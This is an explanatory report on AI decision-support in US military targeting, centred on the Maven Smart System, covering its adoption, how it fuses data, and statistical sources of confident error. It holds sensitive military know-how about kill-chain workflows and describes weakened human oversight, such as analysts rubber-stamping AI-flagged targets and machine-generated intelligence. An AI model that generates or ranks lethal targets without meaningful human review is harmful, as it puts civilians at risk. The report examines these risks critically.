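# AI decision-support systems in military command: how they combine data, and the risks of relying on their recommendations

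## What military decision-support systems are and where they came from

A military decision-support system is software that gives information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. That person is usually a commander or someone on a commander's staff, and the decision can concern almost anything an armed force does, such as where to send fuel, which stretch of coast to watch or whether to bomb a building. Armed forces have used such systems since the computerised air-defence networks of the 1950s. Recent systems put satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and written reports onto a single map, use AI to help mark possible targets, and suggest which aircraft or gun could reach them. The best-documented one is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon and which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

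### Command, targets and the person who decides

Command and control is the way commanders learn what is happening, decide what to do, and direct their forces. Much of the work is clerical, such as collecting reports, noticing that two of them describe the same column of trucks, and drawing one column on the map instead of two. Data fusion is the part of this work that combines reports from several sources into one estimate of what is where. A radar may give an object's exact position without identifying it, while a photograph may show a missile launcher but be six hours old. A commander can learn more from the two together than from either alone, provided they concern the same object.

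The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. American doctrine has six steps: find, fix (pin down the location), track, target (choose a weapon and get approval), engage, and assess. Target validation is the check, before the strike, that the target still matches the records and that the force may lawfully attack it. Both the facts and the legal position can change. For example, a building that housed soldiers when an analyst recorded it as a target may house someone else by the time the aircraft takes off.

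The time available for that check depends on the kind of strike. Airfields, bunkers and headquarters do not move, so staff can choose them weeks or years ahead, build a file on each, estimate the harm to civilians and ask a lawyer to read the result. Militaries call this deliberate targeting. In dynamic targeting, the target appears during a battle, such as a rocket launcher that has just fired and will drive off in ten minutes, and staff have to go through the same steps before it leaves. They have less time to check, but their information is usually fresh, while the file for a planned strike may be old.

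A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in who makes the choice to attack. Once a person has switched on an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets with no further human decision, whereas a decision-support system leaves a person to select or at least approve the target. The distinction has little to do with the amount of AI involved. Harpy, an Israeli drone of the 1990s that homes in on radar signals and dives into their source, is an autonomous weapon with fairly simple electronics. MSS has far more AI but is a decision-support system, at least as Palantir describes it. According to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, the company says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

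The line can shift with use, though. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), an anonymous former senior defence official distinguished a platform that shows people the situation from one that commanders run operations on. The official thought the Pentagon could, in theory, start "doing targeting off of it, rather than just coming up with targets" for humans to review.

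The person approving a system's recommendations can also rely on them too much or too little. Researchers call the first error automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. An example is an analyst who approves a suggested target without opening the imagery because the last fifty suggestions were right. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been the better choice. An officer makes this error if he once saw the software label a tractor as a tank and has ignored it ever since, although it is right more often than he is.

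### From drone video to a targeting platform

Project Maven, from which MSS came, began in April 2017 under Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, as an effort to apply machine learning to drone footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The problem was that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan the American military had more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and some of the footage went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The military's own figures are not public, but CSIS cites the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's imagery.

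The remedy was computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in images and video. Cameron Stanley led Project Maven for part of the early 2020s and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. At a public demonstration in March 2026, he said that people who watch screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things, so the software was originally meant to point them to what deserved a look (DefenseScoop, *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

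Google was Maven's first technology partner, but it withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its part in military AI. Palantir, whose main business is combining data from systems that cannot exchange it directly, replaced Google soon afterwards and has been the chief industry partner ever since. Under Palantir, image labelling became one of several functions. Tom's Hardware recounts that American forces used Maven during the Kabul airlift of 2021 and, in 2022, to supply target coordinates to Ukraine. By the time of Stanley's demonstration, a user could start from a detection on the map, compare courses of action (options for what a force could do, and with which units and weapons) and order a strike in one program, where staff had previously needed eight or nine. Palantir also added large language models, which are AI models trained on large amounts of text. It chiefly used Claude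 from Anthropic, a company with which the Pentagon fell out in 2026.

Officials and journalists often use "Maven" to mean either the Pentagon programme or MSS. The name properly refers to the whole programme, including its computer-vision work. MSS is the software platform that people log in to, and it takes in Maven's detections along with many other feeds. Around 2022 the Pentagon divided the programme between two offices. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, produced the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the MSS licences and managed the text-processing functions.

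### CJADC2 and the spread of the software

Since 2019 the Pentagon has pursued an idea now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons wherever they are, across the services ("joint") and with allies ("combined"). For example, an Air Force drone could find a target, an Army headquarters could decide on it and a Navy ship could fire. The services had bought their systems separately, often with data formats that other services' equipment could not read. CJADC2 is a concept rather than a product, and the Chief Digital and AI Office begins its description, which CSIS reproduces, by stating that it is "not a single system".

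In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million, which moved the Maven Smart System (MSS) from prototype to production, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System*. The plan was to reach thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. By March 2026 every combatant command was using MSS, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

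NATO also acquired a version of MSS in March 2025. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reported that Poland agreed in late 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years to put MSS into every branch of its forces under the name Saturn. According to the article, Poland's defence minister stressed that the servers, keys and data would belong to the Polish military alone.

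Other countries have built their own. Israel's best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on a shared map of the front. China's armed forces are pursuing a concept they call multi-domain precision warfare, which uses networks and AI to find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes at them.

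### The March 2026 memo

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, signed a four-page memo ordering the Pentagon to make MSS a program of record. A program of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the five-year spending plan, whereas an experiment needs new funding each year. Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that this is as permanent as a programme can get in the Pentagon.

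Feinberg tied the decision to CJADC2. He wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of that strategy, and he asked for a plan that would consider giving MSS a permanent home in a future CJADC2 office. He also moved oversight of MSS from the geospatial agency to the Chief Digital and AI Office within 30 days and handed future contracting to the Army. (Palantir had announced in 2024 that the geospatial agency's part of Maven became a program of record in 2023, so the 2026 memo is the second such step for Maven and the first for MSS.)

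People who follow the programme disagree about how much the label matters. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it was not strictly necessary, but saw it as a signal to the services to organise training and maintenance, which they tend to put off until a system has this status. She also worried that more structure could slow MSS, which had grown so fast partly because it had very little. The anonymous former official worried that if MSS becomes the one platform on which all the others depend, the Pentagon will have locked itself into Palantir for a decade.

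It is unclear whether the status has taken effect. Feinberg set the end of September 2026 as the deadline for almost two dozen tasks, though he let the research and engineering office adjust the dates if a task threatened to disrupt service to users. The deadline passed without any clear public announcement that the transition was complete. A much wider licence for the Marine Corps came into force on 1 October. When Vincent (2026) reported the licence three weeks later in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, spokespeople for the Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer her questions.

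The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026) reports that the budget heading it falls under, Mission Command Applications, had about $240 million in fiscal 2026 and would get over $2 billion. But Congress had not passed the year's defence appropriations when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them, and in November the government was running on a stopgap bill due to expire on 11 December, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Stopgap bills generally hold spending near the previous year's level. So the Pentagon had made the decision and probably carried out much of the reorganisation, but Congress had not yet approved the dedicated funding that makes the status worthwhile.

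### How many people use it

Figures for the number of MSS users vary widely, partly because the number has grown fast and partly because some figures are counts and others are estimates. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports the most recent official figures, which James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave at a conference.

| Date | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
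| Before May 2024 | Hundreds of licences | Contract news in Defense Daily |
| During 2024 | "Tens of thousands" of users | Palantir's chief technology officer, to a House committee, in The Business Standard |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 | Press reports that CSIS cites |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 | Mazol, in Harper |
| Spring 2026 | About 80,000 | Extrapolation by CSIS |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 | Mazol, in Harper |

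The figure of 80,000 users is an extrapolation by CSIS. It started from 20,000 users in May 2025 and applied Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months, which gives 40,000 in November 2025 and 80,000 in May 2026. The estimate has held up fairly well. The same growth rate gives 50,000 in January 2026, which matches Mazol's figure, and about 125,000 by late September, when he said only that the number was above 100,000. His two figures on their own suggest a doubling in about eight months. They are better evidence than the extrapolation, but they fall short of an audit because they come from an official who was praising the system and did not explain how the Pentagon counts users.

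The earlier user counts are less consistent. After the March memo, Tom's Hardware still gave 20,000 as the current figure and added that it had quadrupled since March 2024. That would mean about 5,000 users in March 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the "tens of thousands" that Palantir's executive claimed the same year, unless he was counting everyone who used any part of Project Maven.

"User" could mean a person with an account or a person who logs in. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) gives a rare figure for people who log in, reporting that some 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before a training summit in August 2026. Many of them may never have looked at a target, since the Corps also files its routine situation reports through a Maven application. Stanley said in September that the Pentagon was finding uses for MSS in logistics, force readiness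 and budgeting, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The number of people who use the software to choose what to strike must be much smaller than 100,000, but the Pentagon has not published it.

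## How data from many sources becomes a recommendation

The Maven Smart System combines data that other systems collect with the positions of American units. It has no sensors of its own. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, called it "essentially an overlay" in an explainer that Newsmax published in April 2026.

The usual figure for the number of inputs comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. She reports that the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives "more than 179" for MSS in general, which makes a two-year-old count from one headquarters look like a current total. The figure also overstates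 the number of independent sources, since two feeds can carry information derived from the same satellite image.

The main attraction is that staff no longer have to gather the data themselves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Maven and first ran it, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are his own estimate, but CSIS also describes analysts walking between terminals in different places to collect printouts.

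Public descriptions of MSS give far more detail about what it displays than about what it discards. Some of the losses can still be inferred because they occur in any software of this kind.

### From a radar contact to an object on the map

Suppose that an aircraft's radar picks up something moving along a desert road at night. The radar's own computer discards most of the raw signal, and the report that reaches MSS contains only a position, a speed, a time and perhaps an estimate of the error. A user who has switched on the radar layer sees the object as a dot, and nothing in the report shows whether it is a rocket launcher or a lorry carrying vegetables.

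To put the dot on the same map as everything else, the software translates the report into the ontology. This shared data model turns records from different sources into linked objects such as units, sites and vehicles. The radar and a signals-intelligence unit may use different coordinate systems and different names for the same field, but after translation both their reports describe a vehicle with a location and a time. The Wikipedia article *Project Maven* cites a 2024 description of this work as Maven's key technical contribution, because it lets many applications use the same records. According to the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also gave the ontology some of the credit when he demonstrated MSS in March 2026, and said connecting the systems had taken seven years.

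Translation loses whatever the data model has no field for. If the radar operator added that the contact was faint and might be two vehicles close together, that remark may survive only as a note that nobody opens. The model also requires an object to be classified as a vehicle or something else, even when nobody knows yet what it is.

Next, the software has to determine whether the object is new. It keeps a running record of reports on each object, called a track. Tracking software generally predicts where each known object should be by now and attaches a new report to the track that fits best. Suppose an antenna located a military radio on the same road ten minutes earlier. A vehicle doing 40 kilometres an hour covers almost 7 kilometres in that time, so the radar contact could be the vehicle with the radio or any other vehicle on that stretch. If the software joins the two reports, the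 user sees one symbol for an object with a speed and a military radio. The user usually can't see the other possible matches, even if one of them fitted almost as well. The exact method MSS uses is not public.

### The label and the analyst's check

The military radio makes the vehicle worth checking, so someone sends a drone to look. Computer vision software then draws a box around the vehicle in the video and labels it. According to SoylentNews, an MSS screen outlines potential targets in yellow, and friendly forces and no-strike zones (areas that forces must not attack) in blue.

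The software can do this because people have labelled examples for it. Another copy of the Wikipedia article *Project Maven* puts the training set at at least four million images of military objects such as warships. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, a director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) explained that the agency runs everything it collects through the trained models, a step called inference, to get detections. A vision model normally calculates a score for each category it was trained on and returns the highest-scoring one. Unless the display includes the scores, a vehicle that scores 55 for "launcher" and 40 for "lorry" can therefore be shown the same way as one that scores 98 and 1. Things outside the model's categories, such as a family sitting beside the road, may not be marked at all.

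The detections also help determine which images people look at. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, who oversees operations at NGA, said in June 2026 that an analyst begins by running computer vision over an image, and that the computer already helps to choose which images to open (reported in MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*). The pressure to work this way is growing. NGA's director told Congress in April that the agency's data intake will more than triple by fiscal 2032 (Bredenkamp, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, 2026). An analyst has a chance to catch the mistake when the software labels a lorry as a launcher, but if it misses a launcher, there may be no box to check and no reason to open the image.

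The analyst confirms or rejects the label and then adds context, such as which unit the launcher belongs to. Baker said the agency structures these observations and feeds them back to the AI. That should improve the models if the analysts are right, but the feedback can also include careless confirmations.

CSIS stresses that people remain responsible for validating the labels and that MSS makes this quick and easy. Manson, however, told GZERO about an Army artillery targeter who said he was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He told her he ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little sense of why the software had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and it does not establish how often he was wrong. But if the record contains only the word "confirmed", the next person in the chain cannot tell whether someone studied the target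 for ten minutes or clicked after half a second.

### From the target list to the strike

Turning the detection into a targeting item takes three clicks. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes Stanley telling his audience in the video, "Left click, right click, left click". The vehicle then appears on a board much like those software teams use to track tasks. Flecto's summary of the screens lists the board's columns as deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete. Staff move the item across the board as they make decisions about it.

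Target validation, not a vehicle's place on the board, determines whether anyone may lawfully attack it. Stanley's ten-minute talk did not cover who checks the law, or when. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, citing the Guardian, reports that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The article does not explain which facts the software considers or whether a lawyer reviews the result.

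The board also reduces the evidence about the launcher to a name, a type, a location and a status. The user may be able to click back to the drone video and the original radar report, but a busy officer has to choose to do so.

MSS's "AI Asset Tasking Recommender" then compares the aircraft, guns and vehicles in the area as options for hitting the target, ranking them by time to the target, distance, fuel and munitions. In an example from Flecto's summary, the top match, STRYKER1, would need 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The user can change the order by adjusting the criteria. A jet five minutes away might rank first if speed matters most, but fall behind a drone twelve minutes away if the jet is short of fuel. According to The Decoder, the software also considers weapon stocks and how a weapon has performed against similar targets.

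A ranking like this can be wrong if the figures behind it are wrong. In September 2026 Stanley said the war with Iran had shown that the Pentagon needed a better view of its own munitions inventory, according to ExecutiveGov. The list also ranks only ways to strike the target with what is available. In the demonstration, it did not include waiting until the road is empty, following the launcher back to its depot or leaving it alone. An officer can choose any of these options but has to think of them unaided.

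According to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*, MSS can send a person's decision to fire directly to the weapon. The officer who approves that decision sees the result of each earlier step: a labelled object, a confirmed status and a recommended weapon. Whether the officer looks at anything else depends on the time available and the headquarters' rules.

After the strike, drones or satellites record the result. In the demonstration, the target was assessed as more than 95 percent destroyed, with no collateral damage. Overhead video is good evidence that a vehicle has burnt out, but much weaker evidence of who was inside. If staff assess only the damage, they will count a direct hit on a misidentified lorry as a success.

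### Fixed sites and the older databases

The launcher needed a track because it moves. For fixed sites such as airfields, bunkers and barracks, American targeting staff have long used the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains and which dates from the 1990s. This large database of foreign military forces has a record for each facility, containing an identification number, coordinates, a code for its function and the date when an analyst last assessed it. Other records cover units and their equipment.

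Since the late 2010s, DIA has been building the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS) to replace MIDB. Keeping MIDB up to date depends heavily on analysts revising entries by hand, and there are far more sites than analysts. DIA designed MARS to take in much more data automatically and to help analysts notice changes. Public accounts do not make clear how closely MSS is tied to either database.

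The map may not show how old a record is. Unless the display makes the date obvious, the symbol for a barracks that an analyst last checked in 2015 can look as definite as the symbol for a vehicle that a drone is filming now. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces hit a school in a building that had earlier been part of a military complex, according to media reports that Newsmax summarised.

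### Commercial data on secret networks

Some of the data on the map is commercially available information, which anyone can buy. For military users, it comes in four main forms.

| Type | Where it comes from | What it can add | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Companies photograph the ground and sell the pictures | Recent changes at a site, in a form that is easy to share | Gaps between passes, and cloud |
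| Ship positions | Ships broadcast their identity and location by radio | Normal traffic, and ships that depart from it | Crews can switch off the transmitter or falsify the signal |
| Phone locations | Apps and advertising firms collect them, and brokers resell them | Where devices gather and how they move | A phone does not identify the person carrying it |
| Finished analysis | Companies process images and sell the results | Counts of vehicles, ships or factory activity | The buyer may not know how the seller got the count |

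The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is responsible for combining government and commercial satellite data, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). It also buys finished analysis through a set of contracts called Luno. In Defense Daily's *Vast Majority Of Luno Contracts Use Artificial Intelligence, NGA’s Commercial Chief Says*, the chief says 85 to 90 percent of those contracts use some form of AI. So an analyst who compares a military detection with a purchased one may be comparing the output of two computer models, without having looked at either image.

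Phone location data is the most contentious type. DIA told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it bought such data in bulk, covering devices in the United States and abroad. Its analysts needed special permission to search the US data and had received it five times in two and a half years. It is unclear whether purchased phone location data goes into MSS. SoylentNews's list of inputs, taken from Palantir's demonstrations, includes "geolocation data" but does not give its source.

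The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, has published two documents on these purchases. In the first, a January 2022 report that the office declassified in June 2023, an advisory panel found that bought data had become both more useful to intelligence agencies and more sensitive for the people it describes, and recommended that the agencies catalogue what they acquire. The second, a policy framework from May 2024, requires extra safeguards for sensitive data but does not forbid the agencies to buy it. Both documents are mainly about privacy, especially that of Americans, and neither sets a standard of accuracy that bought data must meet before a targeting officer can rely on it.

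MSS runs on classified networks, so commercial data has to move up to them from the ordinary internet. Moving data in this direction is relatively easy. Software checks the files for malicious code and passes them through a gateway, which can include hardware that physically allows only one-way traffic. Even open-source feeds need the right authorisation to enter MSS, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). The process can still be quick. Stanley told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that his teams had met CENTCOM's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the war (Stanley, *Written Statement for the Record*, 2026).

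Moving information down to a less secret network is much harder, because someone has to make sure that nothing secret goes with it. Gateways can release some fixed-format messages automatically, but an intelligence picture that combines a commercial photograph with an intercepted call usually has to stay on the secret side. Even asking a satellite company to recheck one building reveals which building matters, so the company, which is best placed to spot errors in its data, may never learn how the military used it.

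The division also limits where AI models can be trained. The Pentagon cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, the official James Mazol said in September (Harper). This is one reason it wants to build its own centres. According to Stanley, the planned regional centres would adapt models to local data, such as the dialects in signals that CENTCOM intercepts.

The law also separates some data. Title 10 of the United States Code governs the armed forces, while Title 50 covers much of the intelligence agencies' work. Information collected under one may be restricted in how it can be used under the other. Stanley told Congress that two of his projects were "breaking down barriers" between the two kinds of data. He presented this as a way to work faster and did not discuss why the barriers existed.

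Palantir says MSS can help release intelligence to allies. Its unpublished documentation, which CSIS read, describes a portal that tracks disclosure rules, uses a language model to help users search them, processes requests, and automatically sends approved products to partner networks. This is the vendor's own description, and CSIS says only that automating part of the process could speed it up.

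### What language models add

Computer vision draws boxes around objects in images, and the ontology turns those boxes into records. Large language models let people work with the records in ordinary sentences. An officer could type a question such as "Which launchers have moved towards the coast since yesterday?" instead of setting filters on a map. In a typical design, the model turns the question into a search, the software runs it, and the model writes up the results. The answer can cover only what earlier steps recorded, so a launcher that the vision software missed will not appear.

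According to CSIS, Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, described two further uses to Manson. One is finding patterns over time in thousands of detections, for example that the same three lorries visit a site before every launch. The other is helping analysts interpret an opponent's intentions and develop courses of action. The results of both are harder to check than a label on a photograph, which an analyst can verify by looking at the image again.

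Palantir's own material describes the tools in more detail. According to the unpublished papers, Maven Threads lets users work with documents they upload, Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's information, and Maven Logic lets people without programming skills build functions that run on a language model. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asked about conditions on a battlefield and, in one conversation within the program, received information, possible courses of action and a way to advance the plan. The demonstration illustrated functions that Palantir planned to build. A company blog post from March 2026 describes software agents that take detections from drones and suggest next steps. None of this is evidence of how well the tools work in a real headquarters.

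The Pentagon is moving in the same direction. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on software meant to give commanders new target options within seconds (*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*), and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of AI agents.

Accounts of the Iran war differ on whether language models choose targets. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, reports that MSS with Anthropic's Claude generated hundreds of possible targets with exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. Manson says the language models speed up the processes that lead to a quick decision, but do not find targets through computer vision. Both accounts can be true, because the Post's sources were describing the combined system. Vision software, intelligence records and analysts may have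 supplied the candidates, while Claude helped sort them and write them up. That role would still be important, because a commander who has time for twenty targets out of three hundred will mostly consider those near the top of the list.

Manson also reported the best-known figure for what the models contribute. An anonymous NGA official told her that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. GZERO Media appears to report the same claim as a rise from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000. These figures refer to targets the system can process, whereas American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, by Stanley's count, or about 340 a day. The 5,000 figure may describe the system's capacity accurately, but no public test supports it.

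Claude was the first leading commercial model on the classified networks, and replacing it takes work because of the networks' security requirements. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for those networks, though CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would become available in MSS. A new model may make different mistakes, which matters to anyone who has learnt to judge the system's answers. A number of tests have now examined how reliable such models are as advisers.

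### Intelligence reports with no human author

A 2026 article reproduced on SoylentNews said that Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June of that year, and attributed the news to Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth as NGA's director. The date is almost certainly wrong. Michele Bredenkamp had replaced Whitworth in November 2025, and Freedberg (2025) had reported the same remarks by him for Breaking Defense on 5 June 2025, as a description of something NGA was already doing.

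The practice had begun by early June 2025. Whitworth said that NGA had adopted a standard template for these products, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), and that no human took part in preparing or sending them. Breaking Defense understood him to mean that they were circulating at the highest levels of the American government. There seems to be no public report of a separate launch in June 2026. When Baker spoke about NGA's AI plans that month, the process he described still included an analyst, at least for images that need interpretation.

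Whitworth wanted the label so that combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president would know that no person had handled the product. If a machine-generated report goes into MSS and becomes an object on the map, the label is useful only if the officer who later chooses a weapon can still see that nobody confirmed the report. It is unclear from public descriptions of MSS whether the system keeps the label at that step.

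## How combining data can produce a confident error

A machine-generated report that is no longer labeled as such can be mistaken for independent evidence about a target when it only repeats an earlier report. This mistake is harder to catch than a bad photograph because combining data changes both the estimate and its certainty. Four reports derived from the same blurred image of a vehicle can look like strong evidence, even though the image itself looks weak, and an officer who sees only the combined result has little reason to doubt it.

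Data fusion theory describes how much confidence each extra report justifies. It applies to any software that combines reports and to staff who combine them in their heads.

### Weighing and matching reports

The standard way to update a belief is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

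odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A report's likelihood ratio is how often it turns up when the claim is true, divided by how often it turns up when the claim is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a vehicle is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry, and the vision software labels 80% of launchers and 20% of lorries as "launcher". The label has a ratio of 4, so it moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. A report with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because it is equally likely to turn up whether the claim is true or false.

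Positions combine in a similar way. Each source gives an estimate and a variance, which is the square of its typical error. If the sources are independent, the rule is:

1/combined variance = 1/variance A + 1/variance B

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two estimates, each with a variance of 1, combine into one with a variance of 0.5. For example, combining two independent position measurements, each typically off by 100 metres, gives a position typically off by 71 metres.

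To decide whether a new report fits an existing track, software commonly uses a distance test. It measures the gap between the track's predicted position and the report, and divides it by the size of gap that ordinary errors would produce. Engineers call the result the Mahalanobis distance. Along a road, it is:

distance = gap ÷ √(prediction variance + report variance)

Say the prediction is typically off by 400 metres and the radar by 300 (invented figures again). These errors combine to 500 metres, so a report 1 kilometre from the prediction has a distance of 2. If the system sets its limit, called the gate, at 3, that report can join the track, but one 2 kilometres away cannot, because its distance is 4. *MOTLEE* (2023) describes tracking software for teams of robots that uses a gate like this and then picks the set of matches with the smallest total distance.

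Large uncertainties make the test's distances small, a weakness that *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (2015) discusses. Suppose the same report also lies 3 kilometres from the predicted position of a second, much less precise track, for which the combined error is 2 kilometres. That distance is only 1.5, so the test assigns the report to this track instead of the precise one a kilometre away. The paper proposes comparing the likelihood of each match instead, which in this example would favour the nearer track by a factor of about 1.7.

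### Counting the same evidence twice

In the invented example of the vehicle with a 10% chance of being a launcher, suppose two reports arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 9, or a 64% chance. If both rest on the same image, the second adds nothing and the evidence justifies only 31%. Software that multiplied both ratios anyway would still show 64%, so a commander would see a probable launcher when the evidence favors something else.

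This could easily happen in MSS, where one satellite image can be the source of a detection by government software, a vehicle count in a purchased report, a sentence in an analyst's summary and an answer from a language model given the summary. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) uses the term "data incest" for multiplying beliefs received from others as if they were independent, when those others had learnt from one another.

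Sources can also depend on each other without sharing an image. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of measurements that reuse the same map. If the map is off by 50 metres, two drones with separate cameras will both misplace the vehicle by 50 metres, and averaging their reports will not remove the error.

Overconfidence can also grow with every message. *State Estimation* (2026) describes connected robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, with each robot fusing what it receives as if it were new information. In a hypothetical example, two headquarters have each measured the position of a parked vehicle, with a typical error of 100 metres. Combining the two measurements once reduces the typical error to 71 metres. If the headquarters instead take turns merging the other's latest estimate with their own, the stated error falls to 35 metres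 after four messages and 8 metres after ten, although neither has measured the position again.

### When targets are rare

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the objects it flags, because most of the objects it scans are not targets. In a hypothetical area with 100,000 objects, of which 200 are launchers, a detector that catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would find 190 launchers and raise 998 false alarms. Only 16% of the objects it flagged would be launchers.

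The same detector's flags are right much more often where launchers are common. At a suspected missile base with one launcher for every 19 other objects, 83% of its flags would be right. Accuracy figures, including those from exercises with Maven's detectors, therefore mean little without the share of real targets among the objects scanned.

Engineers can make the detector stricter, but it will then miss more targets. Suppose a stricter setting flags only 0.1% of other objects and catches 70% of launchers. Now 58% of the flags are real, but 60 launchers go unflagged instead of 10. Which setting is better depends on whether it is worse to miss a launcher or to bomb a lorry, which cannot be determined mathematically.

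A civilian project ran into a similar problem. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) searched for false ship positions in data from the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio broadcasts in which ships report their positions. Its simplest test, which checked for ships that appeared to jump between one position and the next, flagged many vessels. Most were presumably innocent, since garbled broadcasts are likely to be far more common than deliberate deception.

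### Records that go out of date

Even slow changes add up. If a hypothetical 3% of the sites in a database change use each year, about 26% will have changed after ten years (0.97^10 ≈ 0.74). New data can hide these changes. A recent photograph of a barracks can confirm that the building is still standing, but if the outside looks the same, the photograph is no evidence of who is inside.

The best-known case is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during the Kosovo war. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency. According to DVIDS, the American military's media service, the embassy had moved in 1996, and all embassies in the city were on the no-strike list. But officials explained in the *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* that the main map, from 1997, still showed the embassy at its old address and an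 unidentified building at the new one.

The *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, which CIA director George Tenet gave to a House committee that July, lists three failures. Intelligence officers had used a severely flawed technique to locate the headquarters, none of the databases for validating targets had the embassy's correct location, and the review caught neither mistake. A press report in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000) calls the failure to update a targeting database the most critical, but by Tenet's account the old records explain only why the embassy stayed on the target list, not how it got there. Checking several databases gave little protection because they all had the same gap, so counting their agreement as confirmation was another form of double counting.

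John Hamre, then deputy defence secretary, told the committee that this was the only one of about 900 targets in the campaign that staff had misidentified during target development. That suggests such errors were rare, although a mistaken strike on a warehouse is much less likely to come to light than one on an embassy.

### Reports attached to the wrong object

When two objects pass close to each other, a new report can fall within the gate of both tracks. If the software assigns it to the wrong one, the tracks can swap, leaving each object with the other's history. Suppose a launcher and a lorry keep meeting at junctions, with a 10% chance of a swap each time (an invented rate). An analyst who knew at the start which was which can be 90% sure after one meeting and 76% sure after three. Unless the software lowers its confidence at each meeting, it will still show the label "launcher" with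 the same confidence as at the start.

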